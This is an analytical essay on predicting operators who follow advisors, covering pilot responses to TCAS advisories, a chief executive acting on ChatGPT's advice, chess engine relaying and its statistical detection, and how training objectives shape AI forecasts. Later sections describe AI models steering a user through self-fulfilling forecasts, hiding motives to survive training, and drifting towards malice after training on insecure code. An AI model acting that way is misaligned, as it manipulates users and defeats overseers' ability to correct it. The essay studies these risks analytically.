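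*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to check pilots' responses to 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict standard, pilots were complying with 37.9% of them after eight seconds. Compliance was 55.0% by a second method, which allowed for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change direction.

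Much of the rest was partial compliance. By the second method, 31% of all aircraft moved in the advised direction too weakly and 4% too strongly, while 9% did not respond and 1% moved in the opposite direction. A forecast that an aircraft will move in the advised direction is therefore right about 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time if it also specifies the required rate.

Compliance also varied with the instruction. Pilots correctly followed about two thirds of the advisories to level off but only about a third of those to climb or descend. TCAS typically tells pilots to level off when they are approaching a height at which they already planned to do so, and some of them would have levelled off without the advisory. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that pilots find advisories to level off more persuasive.

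A survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA found that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. As in the manager's week of refunds, the operator has her own evidence and trusts it more. The pilot wants to avoid a collision and the system is designed to prevent one, so it is reasonable to ascribe that goal to the pair. But the goal doesn't predict whether a particular aircraft will climb or descend, which the advisory predicts much better.

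### A chief executive and his chatbot

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and let Krafton fire them only for cause. Will (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, describes what followed in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*.

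In May 2025, Krafton's forecasts showed that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August could trigger an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a pushover, and began exploring options, including firing the studio's leaders. A colleague warned him on 2 June that dismissing them for cause probably wouldn't cancel the payment. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also told him cancelling it would be difficult.

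He kept going and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case negotiations failed, advising Krafton to present itself as protecting quality and fans' trust, secure the rights to publish the game on the online store Steam, and prepare legal materials. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans, took control of publishing on Steam and sent the founders a legal letter. On 1 July it dismissed the three leaders. The court ruled in March 2026 that this broke the contract.

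Kim's goal predicts fairly well what he tried to achieve, and the advice predicts many of the steps he took. An observer who had read his messages in May could have forecast that he would try to avoid the payment, and perhaps that he would fire the leaders, which he was already considering before he consulted ChatGPT. Giving the pair ChatGPT's objective would have helped little, because a general aim of producing useful answers has no particular connection with this payment. Combining Kim's goal with everything ChatGPT told him could also mislead the observer, because a pair that took the warning about the contract seriously might well have paid.

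Even when the means Kim used match the advice, that doesn't prove the advice caused Kim to use them, because nobody can observe what Kim would have done without ChatGPT. A Krafton executive circulated a draft announcement to fans on 4 June, at about the time Kim was asking for the strategy. A company in a contract dispute would probably have written a legal letter anyway.

The record of the advice is also incomplete. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. The court knew about that conversation because he had described ChatGPT's answer to a colleague. An outsider who knew only Kim's goal in early June could have expected Krafton to resist paying, but would have had little reason to predict that it would start with an open letter to 12 million players.

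## Chess players who relay an engine's moves

Nobody could observe what Krafton's chief executive would have done without ChatGPT, but chess comes closer to allowing a comparison between choices made with and without an advisor. A player who plays the moves recommended by a chess program, or *engine*, is an operator with an advisor. An observer can run an engine to estimate what the player was advised, and can use a second program, trained on human games, to predict what the player would have done alone.

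Relaying an engine's moves is usually cheating. However, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) explains that players may generally use engines in correspondence chess, where one move can take weeks, although some events restrict this.

The manager and the model in the shop had different goals, but a chess player wants to win and an engine looks for the moves most likely to win. In chess, both kinds of composite from the shop are therefore the same agent, which wants to win, knows what the engine has calculated, and differs from the player only in ability.

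### The next move and the final result

Chess opponents are hard to predict. Dennett conceded that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three or four in a position with thirty or forty. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar number for a neural network trained on 169 million online games to predict what a person with a given rating would play. The network's average *perplexity* was 4.07, which means that it was about as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely moves.

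It can be much easier to predict who will win. Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which are based on their results. A player whose rating is *D* points above her opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Suppose a player rated 1600 faces one rated 2000 and relays every move from the engine Stockfish 16. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) lists the engine's rating as 3544. The player's expected score is 0.09 based on her own rating and more than 0.99 based on the engine's. The second figure is approximate because engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, but it is clearly the better forecast, and an observer can make it without predicting any individual moves.

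### A model of the player without the engine

Kenneth Regan is a computer scientist and International Master who advises the world chess federation, FIDE, on cheating. In *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, he asks how closely a person's actions agree with an advisor's recommendations, and which agreements are most significant. To answer these questions, he needs to know how often an honest player would choose the engine's move by chance or skill.

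Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, published an early version of his model. It works as follows:

1. A strong engine gives every legal move a value, measured in pawns. The gap δ is how much worse a move is than the best one. The model shrinks these gaps when one side is far ahead.
2. The player's rating determines two parameters. *Sensitivity*, *s*, reflects how well she notices small differences between moves, and a lower number is better. *Consistency*, *c*, reflects how reliably she avoids large mistakes, and a higher number is better.
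3. The model converts the gaps into probabilities. If the best move has probability *p*₁, a move with gap δ has probability *p*₁ raised to the power exp[(δ/*s*)^*c*], and *p*₁ is set so that all the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Adding up *p*₁ over all the positions gives the projected number of agreements with the engine.

Like the policies behind MEG, this model turns a goal and a level of competence into probabilities. It includes no other information about chess, not even where the pieces are.

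In a position with only two possible moves, one better by half a pawn after scaling, the published parameters imply that a player rated 2700 finds the better move 86% of the time and a player rated 1600 finds it 75%. If the gap is a tenth of a pawn, these figures fall to 69% and 64%. In real games from 2006–2009, players rated 2700 agreed with the engine on 56.3% of moves, compared with the model's projection of 56.2%. Players rated 1600 agreed on 42.9%, compared with a projection of 44.0%.

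The last step is to compare a player's actual agreements with the projection:

*z* = (actual agreements − projected agreements) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. If the moves were independent, σ would be the square root of the sum of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) over the positions. They aren't quite independent, so Regan increases σ by an amount estimated from millions of resampled trials.

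This human-only model uses an engine to measure how good each move is, but assumes that the player received no advice. A *z* near zero means that her rating and the positions she faced are enough to explain how often she agreed with the engine. A high *z* means that the model has left something out, but this need not be help from an engine. Regan says that many unwarranted suspicions arise because the official ratings of fast-improving young players lag behind their real strength.

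### How many moves she has to relay

If a player relays every move, an observer with the same engine can predict them all, but a model of human play does better if she relays none. The engine becomes the better predictor once she relays a large enough share of its moves. Tang and colleagues provide most of the data needed to estimate that share. They measured how often people in online games played the first choice of Maia-2, the model of human play, and how often they played Stockfish's. The table uses the strongest of the three Stockfish settings they tested.

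| Group (Lichess rapid rating) | Stockfish | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (up to 1600) | 36.9% | 51.7% |
| Advanced (1600–2000) | 39.8% | 54.2% |
| Master (over 2000) | 44.6% | 53.9% |

"Master" here refers to a rating on the website Lichess, not a chess title. Stockfish predicts the moves of stronger players better because they more often find its moves on their own.

Tang and colleagues don't consider relayed moves, so the following estimate is an addition to their work. Let *r* be the share of moves that the player relays. On her own moves, the engine is right with probability *e* and the human model with probability *h*. On relayed moves, the engine is always right, and the human model is right only if its first choice happens to be the engine's move, which has probability *q*. The two accuracies are then

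engine: *r* + (1 − *r*)*e*

human model: *rq* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

The engine predicts better once *r* exceeds

(*h* − *e*) / (*h* − *e* + 1 − *q*).

The paper doesn't give *q*, but 40–60% seems a reasonable range. The threshold is then about 20–27% of moves for skilled players, 19–26% for advanced players and 13–19% for masters. It is lowest for masters because the human model's lead is smallest for them.

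This estimate assumes the player relays moves at random points in the game. If she asks for help mainly when a human would go wrong, *q* is lower for the relayed moves, and the threshold is lower too. If she mostly relays moves she would have found anyway, the threshold can be much higher.

It also assumes that the observer uses the same engine as the player. If the observer's engine picks only 80% of the relayed moves and *q* is 50%, the threshold rises from 23% to 33% for skilled players and from 16% to 24% for masters. The threshold also depends on which engine is used. The strongest version of Leela, another engine, matched 47.8% of masters' moves in the same tests, which would lower their threshold to about 9–13%.

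### Counting first choices is generous to the engine

These thresholds give a forecaster credit only for its first choice. The logarithmic score also depends on the probabilities the forecaster gives to other moves, which an engine's recommendation alone doesn't provide.

Suppose there are thirty legal moves. The composite gives the engine's move the probability with which the pair plays it and divides the rest equally among the other moves. If Maia-2 gives relayed moves about as much probability as it gives skilled players' own moves, the composite needs a relay share of roughly 58% to score better than Maia-2. A composite that also used the engine's values for the other moves would need less. Still, an observer who wants to know how likely each move is should keep using the human model at higher relay shares than one who wants only the likeliest move.

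There is also no need to choose between the two. A two-agent model gives each move the probability

*r* × (1 if the engine recommends it, otherwise 0) + (1 − *r*) × (the human model's probability).

Suppose the human model assigns a 45% probability to one move and 30% to the engine's move. If the player relays the engine's choice on 10% of her moves, the two-agent model assigns them about 41% and 37%, so its top prediction is still the human choice. If she relays it on 20%, the probabilities are 36% and 44%, and the top prediction is the engine's move.

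When *r* and the human model's probabilities are right, no forecast based on the same information can beat the two-agent model on average. So crossing the threshold shows only that the composite beats a human-only model. As in the shop, the composite matches the two-agent model if the player relays every engine move.

### Better models of human play

The threshold also depends on how accurately the human model predicts moves, and such models have improved since Maia-2. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Maia-3. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous record holder. Unlike Maia-2, it uses the seven previous positions, which helps because people follow plans. If the whole gain over Maia-2 carried over to the groups in the table, the threshold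 would be about 25–33% for skilled players and 19–26% for masters.

*Otter* (2026) uses the clock as well as the history of the game. It predicted 54.7% of skilled players' moves and 57.1% of masters'. Its comparison with Maia-2 relies on the older model's published figures, but the difference is in the same direction.

A model can also be adjusted to one person's games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier researchers gained four to five percentage points this way, but they needed at least 5,000 games from each player, and the method was ineffective with about 1,000. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), adjusting Maia-2 to individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. For most players, an observer will therefore have to rely on a model of people with similar ratings. No model will get close to 100% accuracy, because even the same player doesn't always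 choose the same move in the same position.

### Two good moves can decide a game

A player can change who wins by relaying a few of an engine's moves, even if they are too few for the engine's choices to predict her play. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the effect of such help in games between two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500. A full-strength engine rated 3190 could supply a few of White's moves. Each average in the paper comes from a million games.

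| Help given to White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

A forecast of White's score based on White's own strength is 0.515. A forecast that treats White and the helper as one player with the helper's strength is almost 1. If the helper supplies one well-timed move, the first forecast is closer to the true average, with an error of 0.19 rather than 0.30. If the helper supplies two, the second forecast is closer, with an error of 0.18 rather than 0.31.

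In a game of forty moves, two moves are 5% of White's play, far below the thresholds for predicting moves. So the same observer could reasonably use the composite to predict the result and the human model to predict the next move. Weakened engines don't make mistakes quite as people do, so the numbers could differ for human players.

The result also depends on the opponent. If two correspondence players both relay moves from equally strong engines, we can no longer predict who will win by assuming that one player and their engine together play at the engine's strength.

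### Matches on moves that anyone would play

A move that matches the engine's choice is good evidence of relaying only when a human would probably have played something else. If an honest player would find the move 95% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the player being checked is relaying every move by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If an honest player would find it 25% of the time, a match multiplies those odds by 4. Twenty-five matches of the first kind multiply the odds by about 3.6, whereas five of the second kind multiply them by about 1,000.

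A dispute at the 2006 world championship match depended on this difference. Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of using the engine Fritz 9. In a press release published by ChessBase (2006), they said that in the second game, 40 of Kramnik's 46 moves after the opening (87%) matched the engine's first choice.

Regan's own run of Fritz 9, described in *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*, gave a similar figure, 85%. But he judged that 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced. If Kramnik matched the engine on all of those, the accusers' count leaves 15 matches on the other 21 moves. With so few moves, chance alone typically shifts the match rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, so 15 out of 21 may look high partly by chance.

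A test with another engine, Rybka, looked even worse for Kramnik, with 30 of his last 32 moves matching, including 16 in a row. In an email exchange about the test (Buczyna and Regan, 2006), Regan replied that most of these moves were basically forced and that in several other positions the engine rated two or more moves as equally good. He concluded that there was no decisive statistical evidence of cheating, but noted that this didn't prove Kramnik hadn't cheated.

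*Chess Performance Benchmarking* states that "matching on a forced move proves nothing". Forced moves also can't show whether the human-only model or the composite forecasts better, because both predict the forced move.

### Niemann's moves and Niemann's results

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, withdrew from the tournament and later accused him of cheating. Regan gave his analysis of the game in an interview for The Spectrum's *From ‘toilet-gate’ to anal beads*. Niemann agreed with the engine on 71% of his moves, about ten percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. However, he had many standout moves available, and Regan's model projected 69%. The difference is less than one move in a game with thirty analysed moves.

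The website Pawnalyze looked at how many points Niemann scored instead of which moves he played. It found that his rating had risen faster than any other player's of his calibre, which seemed suspicious. Regan examined two years of his games and found no evidence of cheating. He told The Spectrum that measuring different things had led to opposite conclusions.

When Niemann won the Capablanca Memorial, his moves were about as accurate as expected, but his opponents played worse than expected (ChessBase, 2022). A player can therefore score more points without playing better moves. An observer who saw only the results might conclude that an engine had helped Niemann, even though a human-only model explained his moves well.

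### How rare cheating is

Even a high *z* can be weak evidence when few players cheat. An honest player has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching *z* = 3.54. Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in in-person games, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 cheat online.

Suppose that every cheat reaches *z* = 3.54. Among 10,000 over-the-board players, we would then expect one or two cheats and two honest players to score that high, so a player with that score has between a third and a half chance of having cheated. Online, the chance would be about 96–99%. If only half of the cheats score that high, the over-the-board chance falls to 20–33%, so the score alone is far from enough to convict anyone there.

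With so many people playing, some will also produce striking scores by chance. Regan counts about 100,000 entries a year in notable events, counting each player once per event. Even if all of them were honest, about twenty would reach 3.54.

*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024), a later talk, reports that FIDE considers *z* = 2.50 enough when there is also evidence from the playing site. If three players in a tournament of 500 each reach 3.54, somebody almost certainly cheated, but the scores don't show who.

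Winning streaks cause the same problem. In 2023 Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 fast online games, and Kramnik publicly suggested that this was too unlikely to be honest. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, treat this as a false accusation. Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, and a separate statistical analysis put the probability that he hadn't cheated at about 99.6%. Strong players play so many games online that an unlikely streak is bound to occur at some point.

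Before the game starts, the base rate of engine use determines how much weight a forecaster should give the engine's recommendation. A forecaster who knows only an over-the-board player's rating should give it almost no extra weight, but should give it a lot in correspondence chess, where engine use is normal.

### Occasional help

An engine may start to predict a player's moves better than a human model does before anyone can tell that she is using an engine. Suppose Regan's model projects that a strong player will match the engine on 55% of 200 positions, or 110 moves. If each position has the same chance of a match, the standard deviation is about 7 moves. A player who relays 16% of her moves from the engine would match on about 124. That rate is near the middle of the range where the engine becomes the better predictor for masters. Her *z*-score would be 2.05, which about ten players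 in a tournament of 500 honest players would reach by chance. Over 800 positions, relaying at the same rate would give a *z*-score of about 4.1.

Turk and Polson found a similar gap in simulations. They tested a detector on matches of forty games, analysing forty of the player's moves in each game.

| Moves with engine help, out of 40 | Share of cheats detected |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
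| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Eight moves out of forty is 20%, which by the earlier estimate is already enough for the engine to predict a master's moves better. Yet the detector missed 85% of the simulated cheats at that level, and it hasn't been tested in the same way on real games with known cheating.

Their detector depends on when a player's accuracy improves, while *z* depends only on totals. In their simulations, detection based on totals worked very well when a player got a little help on every move but failed when help was limited to certain positions. The new detector did the reverse, and a combination of the two worked well in both cases.

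Turk and Polson rightly point out that *z* stays the same if the same number of matches falls on different positions. This limitation comes from adding up the matches. Regan's underlying model still gives a probability for every move, so an observer who applies the logarithmic score to each move keeps much of the information that the total discards. If two players each match the engine on 110 of 200 moves, but one of them keeps finding moves to which the human model gave only a 10% chance, that model will score much worse on her games.

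## Forecasting an advisor's answers from its training objective

An observer of a chess player can run an engine to estimate what advice the player is getting, but an observer of the shop may have no access to the manager's AI model and may know only that the developer trained it to raise sales. How much this knowledge helps the observer forecast the model's recommendations depends partly on what they take a training objective to be.

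### A goal, a specification and a selection process

An observer who treats the objective as the model's goal is taking the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the model wants sales and predicts that it will recommend whatever it believes will sell. If one way of raising sales stops working, the observer expects the model to look for another, such as suggesting a discount.

An observer who treats the objective as a *specification* is taking the design stance. They predict that the model will name the better seller because the developer built it to do so. This stance gives no forecast for conditions the developer didn't plan for.

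The objective is also part of the *selection process* that shaped the model. During training the model gave many answers, and an algorithm strengthened whatever internal processing had produced the high-scoring ones. An observer can ask which habits, including bad ones, would survive this. Biologists reason in a similar way about evolution. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later. Even without assuming that nutcrackers want a good memory for places, one would expect them to have one. They do better on tests of it than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds.

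When the cheap lamp sells best, an observer using any of these interpretations will forecast that the model recommends it. A correct forecast is therefore no evidence that the model has the goal of raising sales, rather than working as specified or repeating a habit that training rewarded. To support the goal interpretation, the observer needs a case where the usual answer no longer raises sales and the model finds another way to raise them.

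### Errors that follow from predicting the next word

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text that comes mostly from the internet. McCoy and colleagues used this objective to forecast where such models would make mistakes. They expected a model to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

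One of their tasks was to decode messages in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person who knows the method can decode any message in this way, however odd its content. To see why a language model might not, suppose it has to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, this means maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

If the model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit the input, and the second factor wouldn't matter. Otherwise, several outputs could fit, and the second factor favours the one that sounds most like ordinary text. In one test, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

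The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more common or probable | Accuracy, rarer or less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

An observer who thought of GPT-4 as an agent trying to decode messages would have had no reason to expect the first gap. Assuming that it wants to produce probable text would correctly predict the gap's direction, but would also imply that it might steer users towards conversations that are easy to predict, which these experiments don't test. The selection process explains the errors without assuming such a desire.

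McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do them. They also analysed only next-word prediction, leaving out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had optimised for reasoning. Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks in the original tests, but a gap reappeared when they made some tasks harder. Making acronyms from the second letters of words is much rarer than using the first letters. o1 scored at least 99.9% on both tasks, but it produced far more text on the rarer one. So the training objective can help to predict how much text a model will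 produce even when it makes almost no mistakes.

These percentages are now out of date, and a model that decodes every message correctly makes no errors to forecast. But training on next-word prediction still visibly affected the behaviour of models from 2025 and 2026. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that identifies a chat. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a data file from a programming notebook, and wrote no poem. That makes sense for a system that continues documents, but not for an assistant that is trying to help.

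Another of their tests had the opposite result. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set a problem about dice if a coin lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty versions of this test, the same model before its later training typically gave the two results about equal probability. An observer who knew only about next-word prediction would therefore have missed the effect of the later training.

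### Earning reward and wanting it

Much of that later training is *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that being trained this way doesn't show that a system has reward as its goal. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A robot that has learned to fetch pizza is a reward optimiser if it would choose getting the reward with no pizza over fetching the pizza unrewarded.

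Turner's argument covers simple algorithms that reinforce actions directly. Such an algorithm could still produce a system that plans ahead to get reward, so the argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking. But it does show that the observer needs more evidence of reward-seeking than the developer's use of a reward.

A system can also learn a goal that correlates with reward during training but no longer maximises it in new settings. AI researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes it among the possible outcomes for an imagined future model. If the cheaper product nearly always sold best in the shop model's training data, the model may have learned to favour cheap products.

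*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, treats all these possibilities as results of selection. A motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that the training process strengthens. Under a simplified picture of training, several very different motives can do equally well:

- a desire for reward, or for something closely tied to it
- a long-term goal that the system can pursue only if it gets through training unchanged
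- a collection of narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward.

The essay describes a way to tell some of these motives apart, in which developers credibly offer a system high reward for behaving badly. A system that seeks reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the behaviour away, while one that seeks to keep its influence will refuse, because accepting would expose it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motive.

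According to the essay, training also may not find the behaviour with the highest reward. Current models probably miss many ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them during training. If the shop's model never advised a manager to hide the returns counter, training could not have strengthened that advice, however much it would have increased sales.

### Forecasting from the character

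Marks and colleagues argue that learning to predict text requires a language model to infer what the characters in a story believe and want. They also argue that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that an observer can predict the system's answers by asking what that character would do.

This explains some results that the training objective alone doesn't. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. Nothing in the coding task rewarded this, but someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers changed the training requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider change didn't appear, because writing insecure code on request says little about a person's character.

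This account suggests that the shop should find out how the developer trained the model, as well as for what purpose. If training rewarded answers that concealed breakages, the model may have become more dishonest in general. This is less likely if the developer openly asked for a one-sided sales pitch in the training requests.

Suppose the developer rewarded the model based on the sales recorded on the till, and the cheaper product sold best in nearly all the training data. In the second column of the table, the cheap lamp will actually sell best, but the model has information that a fault makes the till count each solid lamp twice, which would put the solid lamp ahead in the records. In the third column, the solid lamp will actually sell best.

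| What the observer assumes about the model | Faulty till | Solid lamp really sells best | Manager wants a reference for an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants recorded sales | solid lamp | solid lamp | no forecast |
| It works as specified | cheap lamp | solid lamp | no forecast |
| It has learned to name the cheaper product | cheap lamp | cheap lamp | no forecast |
| It has a pushy salesman's character | cheap lamp | solid lamp | exaggerated praise |

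On an ordinary morning, when the till works and the cheap lamp sells best, all four lead to the same forecast. Most of the observer's records will come from mornings like this. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly criticises most existing research on AI characters for describing typical behaviour instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish between possible motives.

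Of these assumptions, only the character gives a forecast for the reference, which makes it especially useful for an assistant that people ask about everything. But it could fail in the case that matters most here. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The system might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that the user likes. It would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal, and an observer who studied only the characters would miss this. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They did not notice it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased the later stages of training, but they did not measure this.

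### When the operator's goals leave the outcome open

So far, the objective has helped the observer guess which product the model will recommend. It can matter even more when the manager asks the model to forecast what she will do.

Suppose she asks the model how likely she is to open a second shop by December. She wants a secure income and thinks either one shop or two would provide it, so her goals don't determine whether she opens a second. But the model's answer affects what she does. A low figure discourages her from looking at premises, while a high one encourages her to talk to the bank and start hiring.

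A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if announcing it makes it accurate. Suppose that forecasts of 10%, 50% and 95% all have this property. If the model announces 10%, she has a 10% chance of opening the shop, and if it announces 95%, she has a 95% chance.

Suppose also that training penalises the model by the square of its error, counting the outcome as 1 if she opens the shop and 0 if she doesn't. For a self-fulfilling forecast *p*, the expected penalty is

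*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

| Forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0475 |

Of these three, a model that minimises its expected penalty will announce 95%, because that makes her behaviour easiest to predict. She will then probably open the shop, even if the model has no preference about whether she does.

An observer who knew everything about the manager but nothing about the model couldn't choose between the three values. An observer who thought them equally likely would forecast about 52%. When the model announces 95%, this forecast has an average logarithmic score of −0.664. An observer who also knew how the model chose would forecast 95% and score −0.199. The gain of 0.465 nats is most of the maximum possible gain over a coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

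But the observer also has to know in detail how the manager responds. If the lowest self-fulfilling value were 3% instead of 10%, its expected penalty would be 0.029. The model would choose it over 95%, and she would almost certainly keep to one shop. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The self-fulfilling values in that example are 10%, 60% and 90%. The first and last both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so an observer who knows that the AI picks the self-fulfilling forecast with the smallest penalty still couldn't tell whether to expect a run.

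### The best forecast may be wrong

The forecast that minimises a model's penalty need not be self-fulfilling. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) show this in *Performative Prediction* with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the only self-fulfilling forecast is 72.2%, which has an expected squared error of 0.2006. A forecast of 75% raises the chance of heads to only 72.5%, so it is 2.5 percentage points too high. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.2000, because the coin has become a little easier to predict.

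For the second shop, let the chance that she opens it after hearing a forecast *p* be

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.5)(*p* − 0.95).

This response has the same form as the one in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, but with different self-fulfilling values. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is now 100%, which gives her a 96.6% chance of opening the shop and lowers the expected penalty from 0.0475 to 0.034. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 98%, which gives her a 96% chance. An observer who expected the model to forecast 95% would be wrong about its forecast but would still predict her behaviour well.

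Most theory about scoring forecasts assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption back to 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, any scoring rule that normally rewards only honest forecasts can sometimes reward a false one, even when exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were often substantially wrong.

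They also looked for scoring rules that would keep the forecast that scores best close to a self-fulfilling one. With two outcomes, this is possible if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and still favour either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling value. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) similarly finds that standard rules can encourage an advisor to manipulate the outcome. It proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

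### What the training has to reward

The forecast of 95%, or 100%, assumes that training rewards the model for making the manager easier to predict. Being "trained to be accurate" doesn't guarantee this. If the developer trained the model only on old records, its answers couldn't change what had already happened, so training didn't favour one self-fulfilling value over another.

Even training on what happens after she reads the answers may not be enough. Suppose the developer announces a forecast, measures how often managers like her then open a second shop, and retrains the model to announce that figure. Each round treats the outcomes as fixed and adjusts only the forecast. If managers respond as described above, a first forecast of 40% leads to a rate of about 37.5%, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecast eventually settles at 10%. A first forecast of 60% leads to a rate of 63%,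 and the forecast eventually settles at 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this kind of training reaches a self-fulfilling forecast, and that the first forecast can determine which one.

So the same squared-error penalty can produce an announcement of 10%, 95% or 100%, and the observer needs to know both the penalty and how the developer used it. Even if training rewarded influencing the manager, the model may never have learned to do so. If it was trained on thousands of questions about things it couldn't affect, it may have learned to give the usual rate for similar cases, and may do the same for the manager's question.

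Developers could also try to remove the model's choice. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed asking such a system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, because somebody will read the answer. He accepts that a useful forecast influences people, but worries that a system with several self-fulfilling answers could choose among them to bring about outcomes it favours.

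His solution is to have the system report a range, which a rule fixes in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability without any forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. If the manager has a 30% chance of opening the shop without a forecast, and repeated forecasting would lower it to 10%, the system reports 10–30%. An observer who knew the rule and how the manager responds to forecasts could work out this range without ascribing any preference to the system. That would be a design-stance forecast, and the system's objective would no longer help determine whether she opens the shop.

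### Predictable only from the objective

If someone says that the manager's second shop was predictable only from the model's training objective, they may be describing one observer's situation. That observer might have read the developer's description of the training, but not seen the model's answer or any record of its earlier ones. The objective would then be the observer's only useful clue, though another observer might predict the shop just as well from fifty of the model's past forecasts.

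An observer who hasn't seen the advisor's answer needs some information about the advisor to predict what the shop will do, however well they know the manager. Even a complete account of her goals and how she responds to forecasts leaves answers of 10%, 50% and 95% all possible. But the observer doesn't have to know the training objective. With a copy of the model, they could ask it her question and read the result, as the chess observer does with an engine. The objective is another source of information, though an unreliable one if training didn't work as intended. Once the observer has read the answer, the objective normally adds nothing, because it affects the shop only through that answer.

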